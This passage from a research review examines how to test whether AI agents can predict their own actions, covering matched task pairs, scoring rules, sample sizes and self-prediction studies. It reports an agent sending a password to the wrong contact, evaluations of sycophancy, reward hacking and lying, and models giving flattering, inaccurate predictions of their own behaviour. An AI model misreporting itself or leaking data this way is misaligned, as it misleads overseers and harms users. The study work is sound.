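| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models had the most trouble when the working group was new. The control, in which nothing changed, matters most for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which failed to complete 61% of requests after the change to C but also 20% in the control. Without the control, readers would attribute all 61% to the change.

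DeepSeek-V4-Pro often chose one group of tools early and kept using it, whether or not it still worked. GPT-5.5 spread its calls across groups. After the change to C, it called all three groups on 51% of requests, so it usually reached the working tool without giving up the old ones. On those requests, the predictions "it will use group B" and "it will use group C" would both be true. An experimenter can avoid this by asking which group the agent will call first.

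Ye counts a return to a previously reliable, now broken group as persistence only if the agent had settled on that group before it broke. Otherwise, the agent may never have formed a habit, or may still be exploring.

Two of the models did much better when given a short instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by taking the share of its calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, then multiplying those shares. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction did not identify the working group, so these two models could evidently work it out from the failures. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly improved, and the experiment doesn't show whether they lacked the skill or ignored the instruction.

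### Failures that look like success

An agent can switch tools only if it notices that the old one has failed. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied how easy failures were to notice. They built 400 tasks from simulated tools and ran each one normally and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit, such as an error code, or implicit, such as a negative number of items in stock. It was also either temporary, so that calling the tool again would work, or permanent. They scored recovery separately from success on the whole task, since an agent can deal with a fault and then fail for another reason.

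Across nine models, recovery was 37 percentage points lower on average for implicit faults than for explicit ones, even after a warning that tools might fail. The difference was 54 points for temporary faults. The agents tended to trust any output in the right format.

Calling the same tool again is the correct response to a temporary fault, but if the fault is permanent, the agent must find another route or stop. An agent often can't tell from the first error which kind of fault it faces, so a single retry is weak evidence that it is acting out of habit, though several identical retries are much stronger evidence.

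Agents sometimes continue with the usual procedure because they wrongly believe the last step worked. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments at which this kind of error was likely, gave different models everything the agent had seen up to that point, and asked them for the next action. In one case, the agent had to send a message to Mark Johnson, but its click to switch chats had failed and the chat with Mike Chen was still open. The agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

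In situations like this one, where the environment had not changed as expected, the models acted on something false in 20.5% to 56.4% of cases. These models are all old now. The researchers also selected moments likely to cause errors, and the model that judged the answers agreed with human annotators only about three-quarters of the time. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents make this mistake.

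Zhang and colleagues distinguish these actions from ordinary mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button because the agent doesn't know the software. An agent that clicks a button that isn't on the page has misread its situation. Freezing the trace would also suit a prediction test that uses two copies of an agent, because both would start from the same point.

### Do failures show recitation?

An agent can fail an altered task for reasons other than reciting the usual procedure. The results from Endless Terminals allow a rough breakdown of the failures. The seven models failed 46.6% of attempts on the altered tasks and 15.9% on the ordinary ones. If no attempt succeeded because of the change, about a third of the failures on altered tasks would have happened without it. Applying the average recovery of 71.7% to the remaining 30.7 points suggests that nearly half of all the failures would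 disappear if the agent knew about the change, and that about a fifth would remain because the agent couldn't handle the change even then.

Recitation is a natural explanation only for the group that disappears, and that group also includes agents that noticed the problem but misunderstood it. The retry figures support this. Mistral-Large-3 failed 76.4% of its attempts on the altered tasks but retried a failed method in only 28.1%, so at least 48% of its attempts failed without a retry. In some of those attempts, the agent may still have followed the usual procedure to the end without seeing it fail, as GPT-5.5 did with the Java service.

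Agents can also repeat a step because of what is in their context, rather than a habit from training. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that the record of a failed call made small models more likely to write the same call again. The models were apparently copying from the trace, since the effect came from the form of the record rather than from a failure to understand the error message. Telling them not to repeat themselves did not help. Dead ends can have a similar effect on larger models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared histories full of dead ends with neutral ones, to rule out the effect of length alone, and found that dead ends made some models less likely to change strategy. One Qwen model switched much less often after only two dead ends, while other models showed little or no decline.

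The table gives one way to tell these causes apart in the date-parser project.

| Cause | What the agent might do | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence with the usual procedure | Sees the build overwrite its edit, then edits src/ again | Repeated usual steps after a visible failure, compared with an unchanged control |
| Lack of skill | Finds the template but cannot write the repair | Success when the task explains the change and the steps it requires |
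| Early stopping | Edits src/ and finishes without running the build | Success when the harness requires a final build and test |
| Poor diagnosis | Sees the old bug return and blames a cached file | Success when the experimenter supplies the cause after the failure |
| Copying from the trace | Reruns the command it has just seen fail | Repetition when the failure record has a different form |

No single measurement is enough to explain an agent's response to a failure. For instance, disclosing the change at the start helps both agents that would have persisted with the usual procedure and agents that would have misdiagnosed the problem. The experimenter can distinguish the two by supplying the cause only after the agent has seen the failure and had a chance to explain it. An agent that finishes early may not know that anything is wrong, so the experimenter should first check whether the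 failure ever appeared in its trace.

Asking for a prediction after the failure can help show whether the agent is persisting with the usual step or has misdiagnosed the problem. An agent that is persisting will probably say it will edit src/ again, while one that blames a cached file will say it will clear the cache. Clearing the cache is neither the usual step nor the correct one, so that prediction doesn't fit any of the four combinations. The experimenter should record such answers and actions separately, because counting them as the usual step would confuse a poor diagnosis with recitation.

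## How to score step predictions on matched pairs

Before the agent starts the task, the experimenter asks it a fixed set of questions about what it will do and writes down the rules for judging the answers. The experimenter then runs the task, finds the relevant actions in the trace, and computes the scores. Writing the rules first matters because an experimenter who has already seen the trace can usually find some reading of a vague prediction, such as "I will look into the build", that makes it true.

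### Six questions with probabilities

Suppose the bug report for the atypical date-parser project mentions that a program writes the files in src/ at every build, so the agent has the cue from the start. On both versions, the experimenter asks every agent the same six questions, such as which program it will run first and which file its first edit will change. An agent that could choose how many predictions to make might predict only that it will run the tests at the end, and its accuracy would be close to perfect.

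For each question, the agent divides a probability of 1 among a few possible answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) contains a similar prompt, which tells a model that it is about to reason through an ethical dilemma, asks it not to solve the dilemma yet, and asks how likely its future self is to consider each of two actions. An agent's list of answers also needs a "something else" option to cover unlisted steps, such as blaming a cached file and clearing the cache.

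The list of possible answers can act as a cue. If the only options for the first edit are the parser and the template, even a predictor with no information about the project will assign some probability to the template. The experimenter can include the template among other plausible files, or let the agent answer in its own words and sort the answers into categories chosen in advance. The generic predictor has to answer in the same form as the agent, because its probability for a template edit might rise from 5% to 20% when the word "template" appears in a list.

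*World Agent* (2026) tests how well language models keep track of a simulated world. The model submits its action and prediction together, before it receives any feedback. For step predictions, the harness should store all six answers before the first action. It should then give the task to a fresh copy of the agent that has not seen the questions, because answering them may change what an agent does.

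### Matching answers to the trace

Each question should refer to an event, not to a position in the trace. If the agent opens one extra file, the prediction "my fourth action will be an edit" becomes false, but "my first edit will change the template" is unaffected.

Plans in free text are harder to match to a trace. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three language models write plans, then used a program to check whether the agents followed them. The program discards any part of a plan that contains no action. It then looks for the remaining steps in the trace, in the planned order, and allows extra actions between them.

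The program searches for the best overall alignment, which matters if the experimenter gives partial credit. Suppose an agent predicts that it will run the generator, open the template and edit it, but it actually opens the template, edits it and then runs the generator. A simple matcher would pair "run the generator" with the last action in the trace, leaving no later actions to match the other two predictions. The best alignment leaves the first prediction unmatched and matches the other two.

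The agents in this study carried out their whole plan in order in 12.1% to 67.9% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, Google's Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. Part of such a decline comes from the scoring, because a single missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that carried out each step 80% of the time would complete 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. Scoring a fixed number of predictions one at a time avoids this effect of plan length.

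People also disagree about whether a run followed a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One published trace shows why. The agent planned to put a pillow on a sofa and then fetch a second one, but it tried to take both pillows before it put down the first. The program's rules treat the early attempt as an extra action, but a stricter reader could say that the agent abandoned its planned order. A question such as "Which file did the first edit change?" leaves less room for judgment, though two people should still code a sample of the traces independently.

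A vague answer to any of the six fixed questions should count as wrong. In the probability scores, it can count as an even split among the options. Oota and colleagues instead drop the parts of a plan that contain no action, which is reasonable for testing whether agents follow their plans. In a prediction test, that rule would let an agent write five remarks like "I will study the problem carefully", add one safe prediction, and score one out of one.

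**Omissions.** A blank answer should count the same as a vague one. *World Agent* similarly scores predictions missing from the end of a list as empty. Sometimes the event in a question never happens. If the agent runs out of turns before it edits anything, for example, the correct answer is "no edit". Such runs have to stay in the data, since dropping them would leave only the runs that went smoothly. Actions the agent took without predicting them should not lower its score, because six questions cannot cover a whole run.

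**Reordered steps.** Order should count only where it matters to the task. If an agent predicts that it will open the template and then the build configuration, but opens them in the reverse order, it has made two correct predictions. When the build has to run before the packages can be installed, the order is the divergence step, and one of the questions should be about which comes first. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) separately measures skipped phases, phases out of order and behaviour outside the plan, then averages the three. A prediction test should not average them, because that would hide which kind of mistake the agent made.

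An agent can change the template with an editor, a one-line command or a Python script. The harness can treat these as equivalent by comparing the project's files before and after each action to see which changed. For commands that change no files, the experimenter needs a list of equivalents drawn up from practice runs. If a command is missing from the list, someone who cannot see the prediction should classify it.

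The experimenter should settle all these rules on practice tasks and publish them before running the real ones. Blandfort and Pawar specified their claims using one part of their data before looking at the results on the rest. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act or hold back, also fixed its criteria and thresholds in advance.

### Accuracy and skill on the date-parser pair

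The table shows invented results for both versions of the date-parser project. A prediction is the answer the predictor gave the highest probability. The generic predictor gives the same six answers on both versions, and the agent also gives those answers on the ordinary version.

| Question | Generic prediction | What happened, ordinary | Agent's prediction, atypical | What happened, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
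| First program it runs | tests | tests | tests | tests |
| File its first edit changes | parser | parser | template | template |
| First program it runs after that edit | tests | tests | generator | generator |
| First file it opens after that edit | test file | test file | test file | parser |
| Whether it adds a new test | yes | no | yes | no |
| Last program it runs | tests | tests | tests | tests |

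On the ordinary version, the agent and the generic predictor both get five of six right. On the atypical version, the agent gets four right and the generic predictor two. A skill score expresses the agent's lead as a share of the greatest lead it could have had:

skill = (agent accuracy − generic accuracy) / (1 − generic accuracy)

The ordinary version gives (5/6 − 5/6) / (1 − 5/6) = 0, and the atypical version gives (4/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that every prediction was right, and a negative score means that the agent did worse than the generic predictor. On the ordinary version, the agent scored zero despite being right five times out of six, because the generic predictor did equally well. The agent's correct answers there are no evidence that it knew anything beyond the usual procedure. On the atypical version, the generic predictor made four mistakes and the agent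 made half as many.

The 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent's whole lead comes from predicting the template edit and the generator run, and anyone who expects the first will also expect the second. The agent and the generic predictor each get two of the other four questions right. The experimenter should therefore report separate results for the divergence step, the steps that follow from it, and routine steps. On a single pair, the prediction of the divergence step can only be right or wrong, so its score becomes informative only over many pairs.

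Skill scores are also unstable when the generic predictor is good. One more correct answer on the ordinary version would have raised the agent's skill from 0 to 1, and one fewer would have lowered it to −1. If the generic predictor gets everything right, the formula divides by zero. The experimenter should therefore add up the correct answers over all tasks and compute one skill score from the totals, instead of averaging per-task scores.

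### The difference between the versions

An agent may beat the generic predictor for reasons unrelated to the cue. It might know, for example, that it always lists a project's files first. This advantage should be about the same on both versions, so subtracting one lead from the other removes it:

difference = (agent − generic on the atypical version) − (agent − generic on the ordinary version)

In the example, the difference is (4/6 − 2/6) − (5/6 − 5/6), or one third, so the agent's lead was 33 percentage points larger on the version where the usual procedure fails.

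This measure has a serious flaw if the experimenter looks only at the difference between the two leads. On the divergence step alone, a perfect predictor has a lead of 1 on the atypical version and 0 on the ordinary one, for a difference of 1. An agent that always answers "template" also has a lead of 1 on the atypical version, but its lead on the ordinary version is −1, because it is wrong there and the generic predictor is right. Its difference is 2, twice the perfect predictor's. The experimenter therefore has to report both leads, and treat a negative lead on ordinary tasks or decoys as a sign that the agent expects tricks.

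### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy ignores how sure the agent was. The log score makes use of the probabilities, and the agent's gain over the generic predictor on one question is

gain = log₂(p_agent / p_generic)

where each p is the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. Suppose that, on the atypical version, the agent gave the template edit a probability of 0.60 and the generic predictor gave it 0.05. The ratio is 12 and the gain is about 3.6 bits. Each bit represents a doubling, so the agent's probability was a little more than three and a half doublings above the generic one. The ratio of 12 compares two forecasts, unlike the earlier ratio of 14, which compared two explanations of how the agent arrived at its answer.

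An agent could get most of the 3.6-bit gain without reading the bug report. The table adds two agents. One has learned that half the tasks in such tests are unusual, so it answers "50% parser, 50% template" every time. The other always gives the template 90% and the parser 5%.

| Predictor | Template edit, atypical | Parser edit, ordinary | Gain, atypical | Gain, ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
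| Generic predictor | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that uses the cue | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Agent that always says 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Agent that always expects a trick | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.2 | −4.2 | 0 |

On the atypical version alone, the agent that always expects a trick has the highest gain, and the agent that always hedges is only 0.3 bits behind the one that uses the cue. Adding the gains from both versions ranks the three agents more sensibly. The hedging agent still does well because the generic predictor is very confident and is wrong on half the tasks. The fairest measure of how much an agent benefits from the cue is therefore its lead over the hedging agent. Over the pair, that lead is 1.1 bits for the agent that uses the cue and would be 2 bits for a perfect predictor.

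The log score is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor gets its best average score by reporting its actual probabilities. A predictor that gives a probability of zero to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so the experimenter should set a minimum probability, such as 0.01, before the run. Cho and colleagues avoid zeros in their transition tables by adding 1 to every count.

### Agents that do not always take the same step

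Suppose the experimenter gives the atypical project to 20 fresh copies of the agent, and 14 of them edit the template first while 6 edit the parser first. A fixed yes-or-no prediction can be right in at most 14 of the 20 runs, or 70%. This limit applies even to an agent that knows its own habits perfectly, so an experimenter who expected 100% would mistake the agent's inconsistency for a lack of self-knowledge.

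Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how early two runs of the same task can diverge. They collected 60,000 traces of coding agents, with ten runs for each combination of model, harness and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task began with 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. A question about where the agent would search first would have had a different correct answer in each run.

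Both runs had a temperature of 0, which in theory makes a model's output the same every time, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change it. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent under test performs. In one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it can bias the results.

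A better solution is to score the agent's probabilities against all 20 runs. Suppose the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to editing the template first, 0.35 to the parser and 0.05 to everything else, while the generic predictor gave them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The agent gains 3.6 bits over the generic predictor in each of the 14 runs that edit the template first and loses 1.4 bits in each of the 6 that edit the parser first, for an average gain of 2.1 bits. The average would have been 2.2 bits if the agent had matched its real behaviour by giving the template 0.70 and the parser 0.30, but only 0.8 bits if it had given the template 0.99 and split the rest evenly. Accuracy is 70% for all three forecasts, because each makes the template the most likely first edit.

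Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the agent's true rate. With 14 template edits in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 48% to 85%, so we can't tell from these runs whether the agent's forecast of 60% was too low.

### How many pairs a test needs

More runs of the same task cannot make up for having too few tasks. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts:

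variance = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs of each. Only the second part shrinks as K grows. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After the first few runs, building new pairs is usually better than adding more runs.

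The six answers from one run are also not six independent pieces of evidence, because an agent that misses the cue is likely to get several of them wrong. The design effect tells us how much larger a sample has to be because of such clustering:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar observations in the same cluster are. If the agent answers six questions on each of 40 tasks and the ICC is 0.4, the design effect is 3, so the 240 answers provide about as much information as 80 independent ones.

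Clustering has a large effect on standard errors in real benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. The typical correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the clusters were so large that the median design effect was still 1.88. For one pair of models, it was 31.5.

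The simplest remedy is to compute one number for each matched pair, such as the total log gain or the difference in leads, and treat each pair as a single observation. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) makes a similar correction in randomized experiments with paired participants, by clustering the errors by pair instead of by individual. The number of pairs needed is then roughly

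n = 7.84 × (s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the score across pairs and δ is the smallest average effect that the experimenter wants to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference in leads of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.6, the experimenter needs about 71 pairs.

Pairs can also resemble one another. An agent that understands one project with generated source files, for example, will probably understand others. If the pairs come in families of five with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, which raises the number of pairs needed from 71 to about 127. To account for this resemblance, *Agents' Last Doubt* repeatedly draws whole task families at random and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval. According to the paper, splitting the same families in different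 ways shows how much the split matters, not how the results would change with new families.

### A paired error rate from medicine

An agent that mispredicts its step on an atypical task may have been misled by the usual procedure, or it may be bad at predicting its steps on any task. A test of medical diagnosis has a measure that separates the two. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions to look for the Einstellung effect in language models. They started from an ordinary case and replaced the findings that identified the disease with findings that pointed to a competing disease, leaving the rest of the description as it was. They then measured how often a model repeated the old diagnosis, counting only pairs where it had solved the ordinary case:

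trap rate = pairs with the ordinary case solved and the old diagnosis repeated / pairs with the ordinary case solved

The table gives results for four of the 17 models and agents compared. The last column, which can be calculated from the other three, is the percentage of the pairs in the trap rate on which the model changed its diagnosis but chose a wrong one.

| Model | Ordinary case solved | Both cases solved | Trap rate | Another wrong diagnosis |
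|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 28% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 6.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 38% |

GPT-5 failed at least one case in about 84% of the pairs, but it solved the ordinary case and then repeated the old diagnosis in only about 28% of all pairs. Attributing every failure to the Einstellung effect would have overstated how often it occurred about threefold.

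The trap rate is misleading by itself, because each model's rate is calculated only from the ordinary cases it solved. Llama3-Med42-8B appears about as resistant to the trap as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it solved few ordinary cases. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it solved both cases in a pair more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models overlook contrary evidence because they have stronger prior expectations. That may be true, but their measure does not show what each model expected before it read the findings. They also started from cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so it isn't clear that the original diagnosis was the usual one.

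Repeating the old diagnosis is an error only if the new findings in the altered case rule it out. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which altered cases to accept, but all three were also among the models tested. As a more independent check, four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met their standards.

To apply this measure to step predictions, the experimenter should count only pairs where the agent took the usual step on the ordinary version and the atypical step on the atypical version. The restriction is needed because a step prediction is right if it matches what the agent does, whereas in medicine the patient's findings determine the right answer. Suppose 30 of 40 pairs qualify, and the agent correctly predicted the usual step on the ordinary version in 27 of them. If it also predicted the usual step on the atypical version in 9 of those 27, its trap rate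 is 33%.

### Studies that come close to the full design

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked agents to predict their steps on matched ordinary and atypical tasks and scored those predictions against a generic predictor. Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, found none among papers from October 2025 onwards. The searches could have missed a study published elsewhere, and a company could have run such a test without reporting it.

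In the nearest study, by Oota and colleagues, models write plans before acting and a program compares the plans with the traces. But the agent can see its plan while it works, so the plan serves as an instruction as well as a prediction. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 traces of coding agents, but the researchers supplied the plans. It found that agents without a plan fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete. *TokenCast* (2026) asks for a forecast at the start of a task, after a look at the initial environment, but the forecast is of the number of tokens the run will use.

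| Study | Part of the design it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | Plans written in advance and compared with traces | Matched atypical tasks, probabilities for steps |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparison of many traces with set plans | Predictions by the agent |
| *TokenCast* | Agents' forecasts about their own runs | Predictions of steps |
| *Speculate While You Reason* and *SPORK* | Models' predictions of their own next tool call | Predictions before the work starts, matched atypical tasks |
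| Blandfort and Pawar | Self-predictions compared with a generic control | Predictions of individual steps |
| Singh and colleagues | Matched pairs of agent tasks | Any predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | Matched pairs and a paired error rate | Tasks that take several actions, predictions about oneself |

A test with 127 pairs, a decoy for each pair and five runs of every version would take 1,905 runs, about 3% of the number that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, so the cost of running it is unlikely to be an obstacle. Building and checking the tasks would probably take more effort than running them.

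## Whether a correct prediction needs self-knowledge

Suppose an agent correctly predicts its first edit on 70% of atypical tasks, while a generic predictor that lacks the cue is right on 5%. The experimenter then gives a different model the whole task, including the cue, and asks what the agent will edit first. This model is right on 65%. The agent beats the generic predictor by 65 percentage points and the other model beats it by 60, so only the remaining 5 points could come from something the agent knows about itself.

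A test of self-knowledge must therefore compare the agent's predictions with those of another predictor that can also use the cue. This makes it stricter than Nisbett and Wilson's comparison, in which the observers never saw the job applicant's file.

### Three controls

| Control | What it changes | What it means if the agent does better |
|---|---|---|
| A different model, with the same information, predicts what the agent will do | The predictor | The agent has knowledge or skill that this outsider lacks |
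| The agent's own model predicts what "a capable AI agent" would do | The subject of the question | Asking about itself adds something to its general picture of AI agents |
| Other models do the task, and the experimenter predicts that the agent will do what most of them did | There is no question, only measured behaviour | The agent's prediction captures something particular to it |

Comparing the agent's predictions with another model's is fair only if the two models are about equally capable. A weaker model may miss the cue, and the agent will then predict its own steps more accurately without any self-knowledge. The best safeguard is to have two models each predict their own behaviour and the other's. A more capable model should be better at predicting both, whereas self-knowledge should give each model an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

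Asking the same model to predict both its own steps and those of a capable AI agent avoids the problem of unequal ability, but the model might answer the second question by imagining what it would do itself. Equal scores on the two questions therefore don't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge. The experimenter also has to check whether the model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour.

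Measuring how other models behave on the same task shows how much of an agent's behaviour is particular to it. If every model edits the template first, an agent could predict that edit without knowing anything specific about itself. This control requires running the task first, so it can't replace a forecast.

### Self-predictions on nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar used all three controls on nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, sycophancy, capability, reward hacking, misuse, lying under pressure and harmful acts by agents, and the other two cover agents that break a company's policy. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

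Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A perfect predictor would score 1 if the measurements had no noise, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

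The table shows the average correlation for eight of the fifteen methods.

| Information | Whose behaviour the answer describes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's own | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | The model's own | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model's | +0.28 |
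| The exact test questions | The model's own | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models' own, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | No question | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless for predicting the models' steps. More information helped, even when the models weren't asked about themselves. When they saw the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself (paired difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03).

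The generic question's small lead comes mostly from PropensityBench, the misuse evaluation, where it scored +0.43 and the self-question scored +0.06. When asked about themselves, most models denied that they would do anything harmful. Without that evaluation, both questions average about +0.26. I think the safest conclusion is that asking models about themselves added nothing on average, not that it made their predictions worse.

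The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging many answers, which is steadier than using a single answer, so it doesn't show that any one of those models knew more about the target than the target did. A fairer test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated +0.27 with the answerer's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02. The difference was similarly small for the generic question, so the models don't seem to have been describing themselves when asked about agents in general.

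One result could reflect a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' measured behaviour, a model's self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with what it did. But this correlation could also come from reading the questions well, since any relevant information missing from the other models' average would contribute to it.

### Noise and how much there was to know

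A low correlation could mean that a model predicted badly, or that the measured rates were too noisy for anyone to predict. For each model on each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given random measurement error. They dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the conditions. For self-predictions from the exact questions, the median score was 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only part of the poor performance.

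They also estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56. On the capability evaluation, the share was only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. With so little that was particular to each model, a failure to show self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it.

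The share reached about 0.97 on the two agentic policy evaluations, where an agent could in principle show the most self-knowledge. The self-question scored higher than the generic one on both (+0.11 versus −0.09, and +0.22 versus +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves scored +0.24 and +0.21, which is better than the target's own answers on the first evaluation and about the same on the second. Asking in the first person may therefore have prompted more useful answers without drawing on private self-knowledge. The results for single evaluations are also less certain than the averages.

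On the agentic tasks, the models saw only the opening state when they made their predictions. They may have failed because they couldn't foresee how a long interaction would go, not because they didn't know their own tendencies. An agent that has to predict its date-parser edit before opening any files faces the same difficulty.

The study also measured rates of behaviour rather than individual steps. A model may know what it will do next in its current project without knowing how often it gives in to pushback across an entire exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model can work out its response to a single prompt while processing it, but that one computation doesn't contain its rate of behaviour across many situations. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about step predictions, but they don't test such predictions directly.

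### The flattering bias

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the capability evaluation, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed beforehand.

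Step predictions could have a similar bias. An agent might overstate how often it reads the build configuration before editing or runs the tests before finishing, because careful programmers do these things. An experimenter can check for this by including unflattering steps, such as finishing without a final test, and asking about both the agent itself and a generic agent.

Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models' self-reports. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

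### Models trained on their own behaviour

The main evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). The researchers asked models about short answers the models had not yet given. In one example, the model must imagine continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and name the second character of its response. If its real response is "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

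Without training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the training examples were the only source of information, neither model should have had a consistent advantage.

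Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. On types of task that were not in the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because the advantage held in both directions, it can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More data didn't seem to help GPT-4o predict Llama, since its accuracy stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

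A second experiment tested whether the models had only memorized facts about themselves. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. This training changed how it answered ordinary questions. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that relied only on memorized facts should have kept predicting its old answers.

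Binder and colleagues suspect that the models internally simulate their answer and then report the property they were asked about. If asked for the second character of the next word after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and report "u". An outside model that would have answered "Everest" would get "v" by simulating its own answer. This would give a model an advantage over outsiders, but it only requires the model to start answering early, not to have stored knowledge about its own character.

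Self-simulation is easiest when the answer is short. The models Binder tested failed to predict properties that depend on longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. An agent that predicts its first edit has to simulate at least one decision, and perhaps several file searches before it. Binder's results therefore give more reason to expect self-knowledge about the next step than about a step ten actions later. Newer models might handle longer simulations.

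*Looking Inward* does not settle what causes the advantage in self-prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn most easily, and that these differences could create an apparent advantage. Testing in both directions rules out a difference in overall ability, but each model might still find it easier to learn about behaviour that resembles its own.

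### Later results on both sides

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report further evidence for self-knowledge in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, then trained models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got the full prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same kind of training. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time.

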